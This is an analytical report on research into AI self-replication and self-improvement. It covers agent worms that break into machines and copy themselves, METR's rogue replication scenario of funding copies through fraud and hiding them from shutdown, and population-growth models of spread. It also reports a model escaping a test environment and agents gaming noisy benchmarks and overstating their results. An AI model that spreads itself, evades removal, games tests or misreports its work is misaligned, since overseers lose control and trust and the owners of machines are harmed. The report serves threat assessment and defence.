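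They also ran one chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave the 27-billion-weight Qwen model a single prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second, installed itself and passed on the original instructions, and its copies did the same to the third and fourth machines. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy could still continue.

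The chain shows that the full loop can run beyond a single server, but one success does not establish a success rate. In separate runs where the agents had to launch the next attacker themselves, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 attempts and the 35-billion-weight one in 1 of 16.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their setup made replication easier. Each target had one simple weakness and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company would normally have. The applications stored login details in places where real ones rarely do. They named the target in the prompt, and it already had suitable graphics processors and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for a real replicator would probably be finding machines on the open internet that have this hardware and that a current open-weight model could break into.

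Getting the weights may be less of an obstacle. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded them from a public website instead of sending them from the machine it was running on, although nobody had suggested this. This partly answers Jamieson O'Reilly's objection about the size of the file, because the new machine still has to receive the file but the attacker doesn't have to send it.

### Spreading through a network

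Palisade's agents attacked one named machine at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an agent into a simulated company network and let it find its own targets. The network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor, and it started with no information about the machines around it.

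Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated test environment. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and launched a copy on 20.4 of them, or 62 percent of the network. The runs produced an average of 5.1 generations of copies and a maximum of seven.

The worm correctly identified the weakness in 82 percent of attempts, but only 44 percent of its attempts to exploit one succeeded. The failures were usually due to faulty code written by the model. The worm still got through the network because different copies kept returning to machines where earlier attacks had failed. A single run in the Palisade test allowed no such retries. This suggests that a success rate per attempt can understate what a persistent group of agents could do, at least where nobody reacts to the failures.

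The experiment also gives some evidence that a worm with a planner could find new ways in. Guan and colleagues set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The agent could look up published information about the flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Administrators could not have stopped these attacks by closing every weakness known when the worm was written, but they could have done so by installing updates quickly, since all the flaws were public.

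The copying was much less autonomous than the attacks. The model kept making mistakes when installing the worm's software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the program, installed what it needed and launched it. With those tools, the worm copied itself to 88 percent of the machines it controlled. The model still had to handle failed automatic installations, but the tools did the routine work at which most of Palisade's Qwen runs had failed.

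In the main runs, the copies did not run their own models either. Guan and colleagues had 30 graphics processors for the whole project and wanted to simulate several networks at once, so all the copies sent their requests to a shared pool of model servers. Only 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with a graphics processor, so even in a more realistic set-up the other 28 would have had to rely on a model elsewhere. At least 15 of the 20.4 copies in an average run were therefore copies of the harness alone, which would stop working if they lost access to a model.

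The researchers tested the missing step separately, on machines with graphics processors. The worm installed a working model server and launched a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). This is good evidence that the parts can work together, but the 20.4 figure does not measure how far the worm would have spread if it had to set up every model server itself. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not raise the overall success rate, because the worm could fall back on model servers it already had. They accept that the pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with a single machine.

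Their network was also far more vulnerable than a real one. Every machine had at least one weakness that the agent could exploit, and the network had no antivirus or active defence running. A worm in an ordinary company might have to search through hundreds of well-maintained machines for each weak one, while security staff looked for it. The researchers left out features for hiding the worm or making it hard to remove, partly to make their prototype less useful to criminals. A criminal's version might be harder to remove than theirs, but people would also be trying to remove it.

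### Running on household devices

Both experiments assumed that a full copy needs a machine with a powerful graphics processor, and few such machines are exposed to the internet. In October 2026, William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic challenged that assumption in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They looked at cheap household electronics such as smart ovens and television boxes. There are millions of these devices, many badly secured, and nobody could switch them all off from one place.

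One experiment spread a 26-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, so each ran a small part. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes about 21 minutes. An agent that needed 20,000 tokens to break into a device and install a copy would need about 14 hours just to produce them.

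According to *Claude团队又搞事*, a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, the researchers divided up and installed this model themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly capable model can run on such hardware, but not that a model can install itself there without human help.

A second test covered installation on unfamiliar machines, the step that gave Guan's worm so much trouble. A small model, with 9 billion weights, had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight, without needing separate instructions for each type. Copies also became better at installation when earlier copies left them notes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

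The test closest to real replication used eight cloud machines behind a firewall that imitated Android devices. The agent started on one and had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 量子位. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

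Zhou and Freeman made the task easier in two important ways. First, the imitation devices had an open connection that required no login, so the agent did not have to break in. The researchers call their result an upper bound on real-world success for that reason. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 was also too big for the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server. The model it installed on them had only 8 billion weights and was weaker than GLM-5.2, just as Claude installed a weaker model in the Palisade test.

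Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux software project, wrote that the researchers had designed the test to succeed and had still not shown what their headline claimed. He pointed out that the researchers' software launched the agents, the agents were explicitly told to spread, and the machines were open to anyone. The machine learning researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology news site The Register raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the work as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

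Kurtzer is right that no model in these tests spread on its own across real household devices. Zhou and Freeman agree: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). The test also did not measure whether any model could get past security protections. But the complaint that they engineered the test to succeed is less convincing, because the smaller models failed under the same favourable conditions. The test therefore distinguished models that could carry out the whole process from models that could not.

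The headline says only that models "may be capable" of this, and it rests partly on a forecast. Zhou and Freeman estimated from the past rate of improvement in small open-weight models that one with at most 30 billion weights would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this estimate rough, and it holds only if small models keep improving at that rate. In early December 2026, it was too soon to call the forecast wrong. They think small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after a model reaches that level.

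Even if the forecast comes true on time, the small model will only have matched GLM-5.2 on a test with unlocked devices. It would also have to fit on the devices it was attacking. The 26-billion-weight model needed 15 TV boxes, so each independent copy might have to capture a group of boxes and keep them connected while running very slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect a population of such copies to take days to double.

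Much smaller models fit on a single device but are less dependable. Adrian Saxton, a blogger on AI security, put a one-billion-weight model on the inexpensive computer that controls part of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. This was an informal trial of one old model, so it is weak evidence about the best small models of late 2026. But an agent that makes this kind of mistake would have trouble completing a long installation on someone else's device.

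### What nobody has demonstrated

No published test has shown an AI system spreading through defended computers for a long time, without being told to, while its copies cover their own costs.

The lack of defenders matters most in the fourth step of the cycle, staying running. Palisade's researchers ended their chain after less than three hours. Guan's worm ran for a week, but nobody was removing copies, repairing the weaknesses or disconnecting machines. AISI had already found that models were poor at keeping their access to compute, and there is little reason to think this has changed, because none of the later experiments put much pressure on the copies. Stronger models can exploit more than planted weaknesses. Air and colleagues mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real ones and got out of an isolated test environment. However, that incident did not involve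 copying any weights, so it doesn't show how well a model of that strength could maintain a spreading population.

All three of the 2026 network experiments also began with an instruction to spread. The propensity tests gave no such instruction, but they used simulated opportunities or clusters where making copies was part of the job. Nobody has reported an agent that started copying itself during unrelated work, broke into outside machines to do it and kept going.

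The researchers or their institutions paid for every machine used in the replication tests. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm running on stolen compute costs its creator nothing for each new infection, which is true as long as the theft continues. The machine's owner still pays for it, and may notice a graphics processor running at full power for no obvious reason. A system that rented compute honestly would avoid that problem but would need an income and an account. The models in RepliBench had difficulty with the identity checks that some cloud providers require, and none of the replication tests required a copy to earn money.

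These gaps protect people much better against an AI system acting alone than against a criminal using one. A criminal can supply the instruction to spread, rent the first machine with a stolen card and restart the process whenever it dies out. The main obstacle left is how well other people's computers are defended.

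## How fast could a population of copies grow, and what would limit it?

A population of copies grows if the copies make new ones faster than people remove them, and it can't grow past the number of machines able to host one. Ecologists and epidemiologists describe this kind of growth with a standard equation:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − dN

N is the number of copies, and dN/dt is the rate at which that number changes. The copying rate, b, is the number of new copies one copy makes per day while every suitable machine is still free. K is the number of machines that could host a copy, so 1 − N/K is the share of them still free. As that share shrinks, copies waste more of their effort on machines that already have one. The removal rate, d, is the share of copies that people delete or disconnect each day. (The d in dN/dt is ordinary calculus notation and has nothing to do with removal.)

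If people remove 10 percent of the copies each day, a copy lasts ten days on average. More generally, if they remove a fraction d each day, a copy lasts 1/d days on average. If it makes b new copies a day, it leaves b/d successors in all. This is the reproduction number of a young population, when almost every machine is free. The population grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one, however many machines are available.

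A growing population levels off when new copies only replace the ones people remove, so that bN(1 − N/K) = dN. Here N is the number of copies, K is the number of machines they could occupy, b is the rate at which each copy would replicate if all the machines were free, and d is the rate at which people remove each copy. Solving for N gives N = K(1 − d/b). With no removal, the copies end up on all K machines. If b is twice d, they end up on half.

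### A worked example

If the population doubles every three days when nobody removes copies, its growth rate b is ln(2)/3, or about 0.231 a day. One copy then becomes 100,000 in ln(100,000)/0.231 days, or about 50. If people remove 10 percent of the copies a day, the growth rate falls to 0.231 − 0.1 = 0.131 a day, and the same growth takes about 88 days. The population stops growing if people remove more than about 23 percent a day.

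| Removed per day | Reproduction number | Doubling time | Time from 1 copy to 100,000 | Share of hosts occupied in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 3 days | 50 days | 100% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 3.8 days | 64 days | 78% |
| 10% | 2.3 | 5.3 days | 88 days | 57% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 22 days | 371 days | 13% |
| 25% | 0.9 | shrinks | never | 0% |

The times in the table do not account for the limit on hosts. With a million suitable machines and 10 percent removal, the limit adds about a day. With 200,000 machines it adds 16 days, and with 150,000 the population settles at about 85,000, so it never reaches 100,000.

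Each increase in removal has a larger effect than the last. The first 10 percentage points delay the population's growth by 38 days, the next 10 delay it by more than nine months, and a few more eliminate the population. Defenders therefore don't need to find every copy, but a modest effort may seem to achieve little until it nears the threshold.

The equation also treats N as continuous, which describes the first few copies poorly. If each copy independently faces the same risk of removal, a line started by a single copy eventually dies out with probability d/b. At 10 percent removal, that probability is 43 percent, even though the average copy leaves 2.3 successors. If ten copies are released at once, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 0.02 percent. So a lone agent that got loose by accident might well die out, while a criminal could release many copies or keep starting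 again.

### Code Red and Slammer

Researchers recorded two large outbreaks of ordinary worms closely enough to check the equation. Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Its first version chose addresses with a random number generator that started from the same values on every machine, so all the copies tried the same addresses and the worm hardly spread. A corrected version appeared on 19 July, and Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, counted more than 359,000 computers infected in under 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

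In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted the equation, without its removal term, to records of the outbreak. They found that each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others an hour. Moore and colleagues got a good fit with 1.6. At those rates, the population doubles every 23 to 26 minutes.

Code Red levelled off mainly because it ran out of servers to infect. The number of copies stopped rising a few hours before a limit in the worm's own code halted the spread at midnight Universal Time. Some owners had patched, restarted or disconnected their machines during the day, but this had a small effect by comparison.

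Machines with inaccurate clocks kept the worm going, and it spread widely again on 1 August, at a slower rate of 0.7 new infections per copy an hour. A worm that searches at random finds victims at a rate proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40 percent of the original. Direct checks suggest a smaller drop, which may not fully explain the slower growth. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day and found that owners had patched only about 32 percent by the start of August. The second outbreak still reached about 275,000 machines, 77 percent of the first total.

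Removal rates also differ widely between places. By 14 August, owners had patched about 60 percent of the machines affected by Code Red in the United States but only 13 percent of those in China. A worm can survive where people remove it slowly, even if it would die out at the worldwide average rate, and Code Red kept coming back every month.

The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. It infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and at least 75,000 in total. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that each copy initially infected seven machines a minute. They give doubling times of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red, but both figures appear to be 1/b, the average time a copy takes to infect one machine. The formula in the worked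 example, ln 2 divided by b, gives about 6 seconds and 26 minutes. On either measure, Slammer doubled more than 200 times as fast as Code Red.

Slammer spread faster than Code Red because each copy could search more quickly. Code Red was about 4 kilobytes long and had to wait for an answer from each address it tried. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) explain in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that Slammer fitted into one 404-byte message and needed no answer. Early on, an average copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second, compared with roughly 11 for Code Red.

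For a worm that picks addresses at random, b is the rate at which it tries addresses multiplied by the share that are vulnerable. Slammer tried 4,000 addresses a second, and about 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, which gives about four infections a minute. That is fairly close to the measured seven, and some of the gap may exist because 75,000 is a minimum.

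Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because the copies were competing for the same network connections, and some networks had failed under the load. Soon afterwards, few vulnerable machines were left. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could, so the removal rate during growth was effectively zero.

### An AI worm needs more from each host

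An AI worm has to copy far more data. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the weights of Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index that May, at 500 gigabytes, over a billion times the size of Slammer's message. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 67 minutes, long enough for the number of machines infected by Code Red to double twice.

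A smaller model would cut the transfer time to minutes, so searching for hosts is probably the greater difficulty. An agent has to study each target and work out an attack, which it can't do thousands of times a second. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested went from one copy to about 20 in a week, doubling about every 1.6 days, but suitable targets would be much rarer on the open internet. Zhou and Freeman similarly guess that copies on household devices would take days to double, so the three-day doubling time in the worked example is a reasonable assumption, though nobody has measured it in the wild.

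The number of possible hosts is also hard to define for an AI worm. Most copies in Guan and colleagues' test had the harness without the model, and such copies can outnumber the machines able to run the model. But each machine running the model can answer only a limited number of requests.

The limit on the number of copies is lower for very large models. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 buyers had received enough of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips to fill about 48,000 racks, which made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. The memory in all those racks could hold about 1.6 million copies of a 500-gigabyte model, with none left over for running them. That is only about four times the number of machines Code Red infected in a day. Professional operators run most of these racks, whereas most of the infected machines that researchers could classify were on home or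 small-business connections, and many of their owners probably did not know they were running a web server.

There could be many more agents than copies of the weights, because one copy loaded into memory can serve many agents at once. The agents share the same weights, but each needs its own instructions and working memory.

### Growth by earning

A system that rents its compute has to pay for it. Suppose one copy earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run, and needs s dollars to set up another copy. Its surplus is e − c, so its copying rate is:

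b = (e − c)/s

A copy that earns less than it costs makes no successors and stops when its savings run out. No defender has to find it.

Published prices give a rough value for c. Epoch AI estimates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, or about $12 per million. An agent continuously producing 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thinks users would accept, would cost about $36 a day, or $13,000 a year.

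If each new copy requires a month of compute paid in advance, s is about $1,080. A copy earning $50 a day has $14 left after paying for its own compute, which gives b ≈ 0.013 and a doubling time of about 53 days. To double every three days, it would have to earn about $285 a day, or eight times what it costs to run. Renting by the hour would make s much smaller and growth potentially much faster, but each new copy would have to find paying work almost immediately.

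Finding work gets harder as the population grows. Suppose all the copies together can earn at most M dollars a day, because there are only so many customers to serve or victims to defraud. With N copies, each earns at most M/N on average, and growth stops when this falls to c, the daily cost of running a copy. The population can't exceed M/c, even if there are plenty of free machines and nobody is removing copies. In practice growth would probably stop earlier, since copies of the same model tend to be good at the same jobs and would undercut one another.

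### METR's analysis

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, November 2024) describes the stages this kind of growth would require. METR's researchers consulted outside specialists for the analysis. Agents first come to operate outside anyone's control. They then acquire money and spend it on compute to run more copies of themselves. To last, the population also has to prevent the authorities from shutting it down.

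METR considered business email compromise as a source of income. In this type of fraud, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and persuade a company to send them money. METR calculated that agents with 5 percent of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An AI agent is not a legal entity, which could make it difficult to buy chips, but METR thought shell companies would probably get past basic identity checks. It also considered gaming graphics cards, which it estimated made up about 10 percent of the compute then available for running models.

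METR was pessimistic about shutting the agents down. It thought they could spread over many small groups of machines. After talking to specialists, it concluded that agents could probably hide most of these groups if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. It found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication.

This outcome is possible only under some generous conditions. The 5 percent share is an assumption used to show how much money is at stake, not a forecast of what agents would win from existing criminals. The judgement about hiding also assumes that the agents are competent, but in AISI's tests the following year, models had trouble with some cloud providers' identity checks.

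METR gave the threat of rogue agents replicating a lower priority than other threats, because it was unclear whether replication would be an important part of the danger from such agents. An agent able to cause a catastrophe might not need a large population to do it. This argument is weaker for ordinary crime, where more copies could mean more victims.

### The same calculation at 2026 prices

At $13,000 per agent per year, an income of $200 million would pay for about 15,000 agents running continuously, and $900 million would pay for about 68,000. These figures assume that the agents spend all their income on compute at list prices. Even the larger population would be only about two-thirds of the 100,000 copies in the worked example.

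Hardware would not be the limit at this scale. Epoch AI estimated that the 48,000 racks could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending mostly on how much text the model reads for each request. At 35 tokens a second per agent, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million agents. The rogue population would need at most about half a percent of that capacity.

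Capacity has grown since then. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the amount of agent work the world's chips can support grew nearly twice as much as their raw computing power. At 4.6 times a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months. This is too slow to matter to a population that doubles every three days, since K would rise by only about 23 percent in 50 days, but it matters more to one that grows by saving up.

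Falling prices could raise or lower the ratio of e to c. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. If earnings stayed the same, this would let METR's hypothetical agents run many more copies. But companies and human criminals can buy the same cheap agents, and their competition would reduce what a rogue copy could earn.

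The price of compute could also rise for a time. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, and warned of a shortage, although it called the comparison highly uncertain. Rogue copies would have to outbid paying businesses for compute in a shortage. By October, Li and Bye were asking whether demand would keep up or leave a glut of agents. A glut would make compute cheap, but it would also lower the price of the work the copies were trying to sell.

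The 2026 figures count most against the hiding part of METR's scenario, because large models are much cheaper to run in bulk. Chips have to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but one reading can serve hundreds of users. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, before it adjusts for real-world inefficiencies, a rack takes about 0.87 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user and only about 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 869 users. The $12 price depends on this sharing. Agents scattered over many small hidden sites would lose much of the saving, while gathering in one place to keep it would make them easier to switch off together.

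Gaming cards have a similar problem, because a high-end card has about 32 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K2.6 would need at least 16 linked cards. Smaller models fit on one card but are less capable and would probably earn less. Gaming cards have probably also become a smaller share of the total as companies have filled data centres with specialised chips.

There is little sign so far that AI has made crime against ordinary people more common. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is only weak evidence about METR's income estimate, because businesses are the main victims of the fraud METR considered. *Data Insights* also reports that the best open-weight model is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, so agents running on open weights would often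 face defenders with better tools.

Stealing compute avoids most of these costs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to develop working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Running one agent for four weeks costs about the same, and a single attack might work on many computers. However, most computers with a browser could not host a large model, and the owners of stolen machines could remove the copies running on them.

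The hardware is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Most of the machines that could host a rogue population that needed large models would therefore be in these two countries, and their operators have a strong commercial interest in knowing who is using them.

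## Do more copies mean more capable AI?

A thousand copies of an AI model can do more work than one copy, but they have the same weights, so they all start with the same knowledge, skills and blind spots. Capability growth, an increase in what a single system can do, has to come from something other than copying, such as better training, a better harness or selection among copies that differ.

Extra copies help most with problems that a single copy solves occasionally. If one attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). More attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success. Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things, so their attempts are not fully independent and the real figure would be below 87 percent.

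### How far copies can divide the work

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much faster a job gets when more processors share it. The same limit applies to copies of a model. Suppose a job would take one copy 100 days, and 95 days' worth of it can be divided, while the other 5 days' worth has to happen in order. A thousand copies would get through the divisible part in a little over two hours, but the rest would still take 5 days. In general:

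S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

S is how many times faster the job gets, f is the share of the work that can be divided, and n is the number of copies. With f at 95 percent, ten copies finish 6.9 times faster, a hundred finish 16.8 times faster and a thousand finish 19.6 times faster. The speedup can't exceed 20 times, however many copies there are. Real speedups would be smaller, because the formula leaves out the time copies spend assigning tasks, waiting for each other and combining their results.

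Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run into the same limit. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how human code review became a bottleneck once AI was writing much more of the company's code. Some experiments also have to run one after another, because the result of one often determines which to run next.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the size of the job is fixed. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. Some jobs also divide almost perfectly. A thousand agents can try to defraud a thousand companies without waiting for one another, and a worm's copies can attack different machines at the same time. Amdahl's limit therefore offers little protection against crimes that consist of many separate attempts, but it matters much more for a long project with one result, such as designing a better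 AI model.

Copies can also achieve things together that one copy could not. They can specialise, with one reading the literature while another writes code, to complete a project too large for one agent's working memory. They can try different approaches and pool what they find. Trying different approaches helped the worm that Guan and colleagues tested, because some copies broke into machines that others had failed to enter.

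Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment in which it gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

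This is good evidence that a group of agents can make progress on a research problem, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from pooling. The agents worked far more hours than the two people did, and Anthropic does not compare them with a single agent given the same total time. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which let the agents tell which of their many attempts had worked. The winning method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

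Wide search depends heavily on that kind of reliable score. An agent trying to break into a computer can check whether it got in, but a thousand research proposals are much less useful if nobody can tell which are good.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, is a separate loop from copying.

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He thought this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

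His argument explains why an improvement might lead to another improvement, but not why the next one should come sooner. Better designers may face harder problems, because earlier designers have already found the easy solutions. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get better, progress continues but slows down.

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered AI systems that could do all of AI research and development without people. Better software lets the same chips do more useful work, so these systems could in principle keep improving AI without new chips. Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly past research effort had improved AI algorithms, and concluded that this feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

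A simple growth model shows what this conclusion depends on. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a fixed set of chips:

dA/dt = A^(1 + p − q)

The return to research effort, p, measures how much research benefits from better software. Each doubling of A multiplies effective research effort by 2^p. The rate at which ideas get harder to find, q, measures the opposing effect, with each doubling of A making the next doubling 2^q times as hard. Dividing effort by difficulty gives the percentage growth rate of A, which is A^(p − q). Multiplying that by A gives the formula.

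If p equals q, the two effects cancel and A doubles at regular intervals. In general, each doubling takes 2^(q − p) times as long as the one before, so doublings speed up if p exceeds q and slow down if q exceeds p. With p = 1 and q = 0.8, the factor is 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87, so each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. With p = 1 and q = 1.25, it is 2^0.25 ≈ 1.19, or about 19 percent more time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

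| | p = 1, q = 0.8 | p = 1, q = 1 | p = 1, q = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| Time for all ten | 5.8 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings multiply A by about a thousand. Small differences in q therefore determine whether AI software takes six years or a quarter of a century to improve a thousandfold. Nobody can measure q very precisely.

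With p = 1 and q = 0.8, the formula makes A infinite after about 7.7 years, but real software would run into limits well before then. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents a more detailed model that includes the distance to those limits.

The model also accounts for Amdahl's limit by allowing for diminishing returns to parallel labour. If doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the rate of research, p is lower. When q = 0.8, lowering p from 1 to 0.7 makes progress slow down instead of speed up, with each doubling taking about 7 percent longer than the last. Whether there is an explosion could therefore depend on how well copies work together.

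The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do an essential part of it, better software increases only the research effort that comes from AI, so improvements in AI only partly feed back into further progress.

### How much AI research AI can do

AI already does a large share of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026. The company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024, though Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled people's output, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower.

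METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data to examine how fast the models themselves were improving. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

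An eightfold increase in code has therefore come with roughly a twofold increase in the speed of progress. Amdahl's formula predicts this pattern if writing code is only part of AI research. A twofold increase is still large, and faster progress should produce better AI assistants sooner.

OpenAI's models show similarly mixed results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs its models. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July 2026, carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Luna was cheaper and less capable than Sol, whereas self-improvement requires a model to produce something better than itself. OpenAI's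 *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

People still choose most of the research questions, so it matters whether AI has good research judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this on eight new AI research problems. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a type of data-centre chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

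Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human run. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore reach a given result much faster, but their best results are still improving at the old rate. The problems also came with a clear and fast measure of success, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the measure on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

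Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 solutions by the models. None contained a major component that was new to the research literature, but the human experts' solutions didn't either. Most of the experts combined known methods, as the more successful models did. So we can't tell from this test whether people are better at invention, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip is too little for either to invent much.

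*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of invention, which Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new training method. It compared their results with those of a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI system had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

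Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". More agents could make the same mistake on a larger scale, since more attempts at a noisy test produce more lucky results. Both models' reports also exaggerated how new and useful their methods were, so people had to check everything.

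The comparison set a high standard for the models, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and many human research projects produce nothing comparable. But newer models whose training data probably included the human paper also failed to match its results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

AI has done poorly on other tests of less clearly defined work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that papers written by agents were rejected in a Princeton University project called CRUX. The AI company Prime Intellect ran research agents built on several recent models and found that none produced a fundamentally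 new method.

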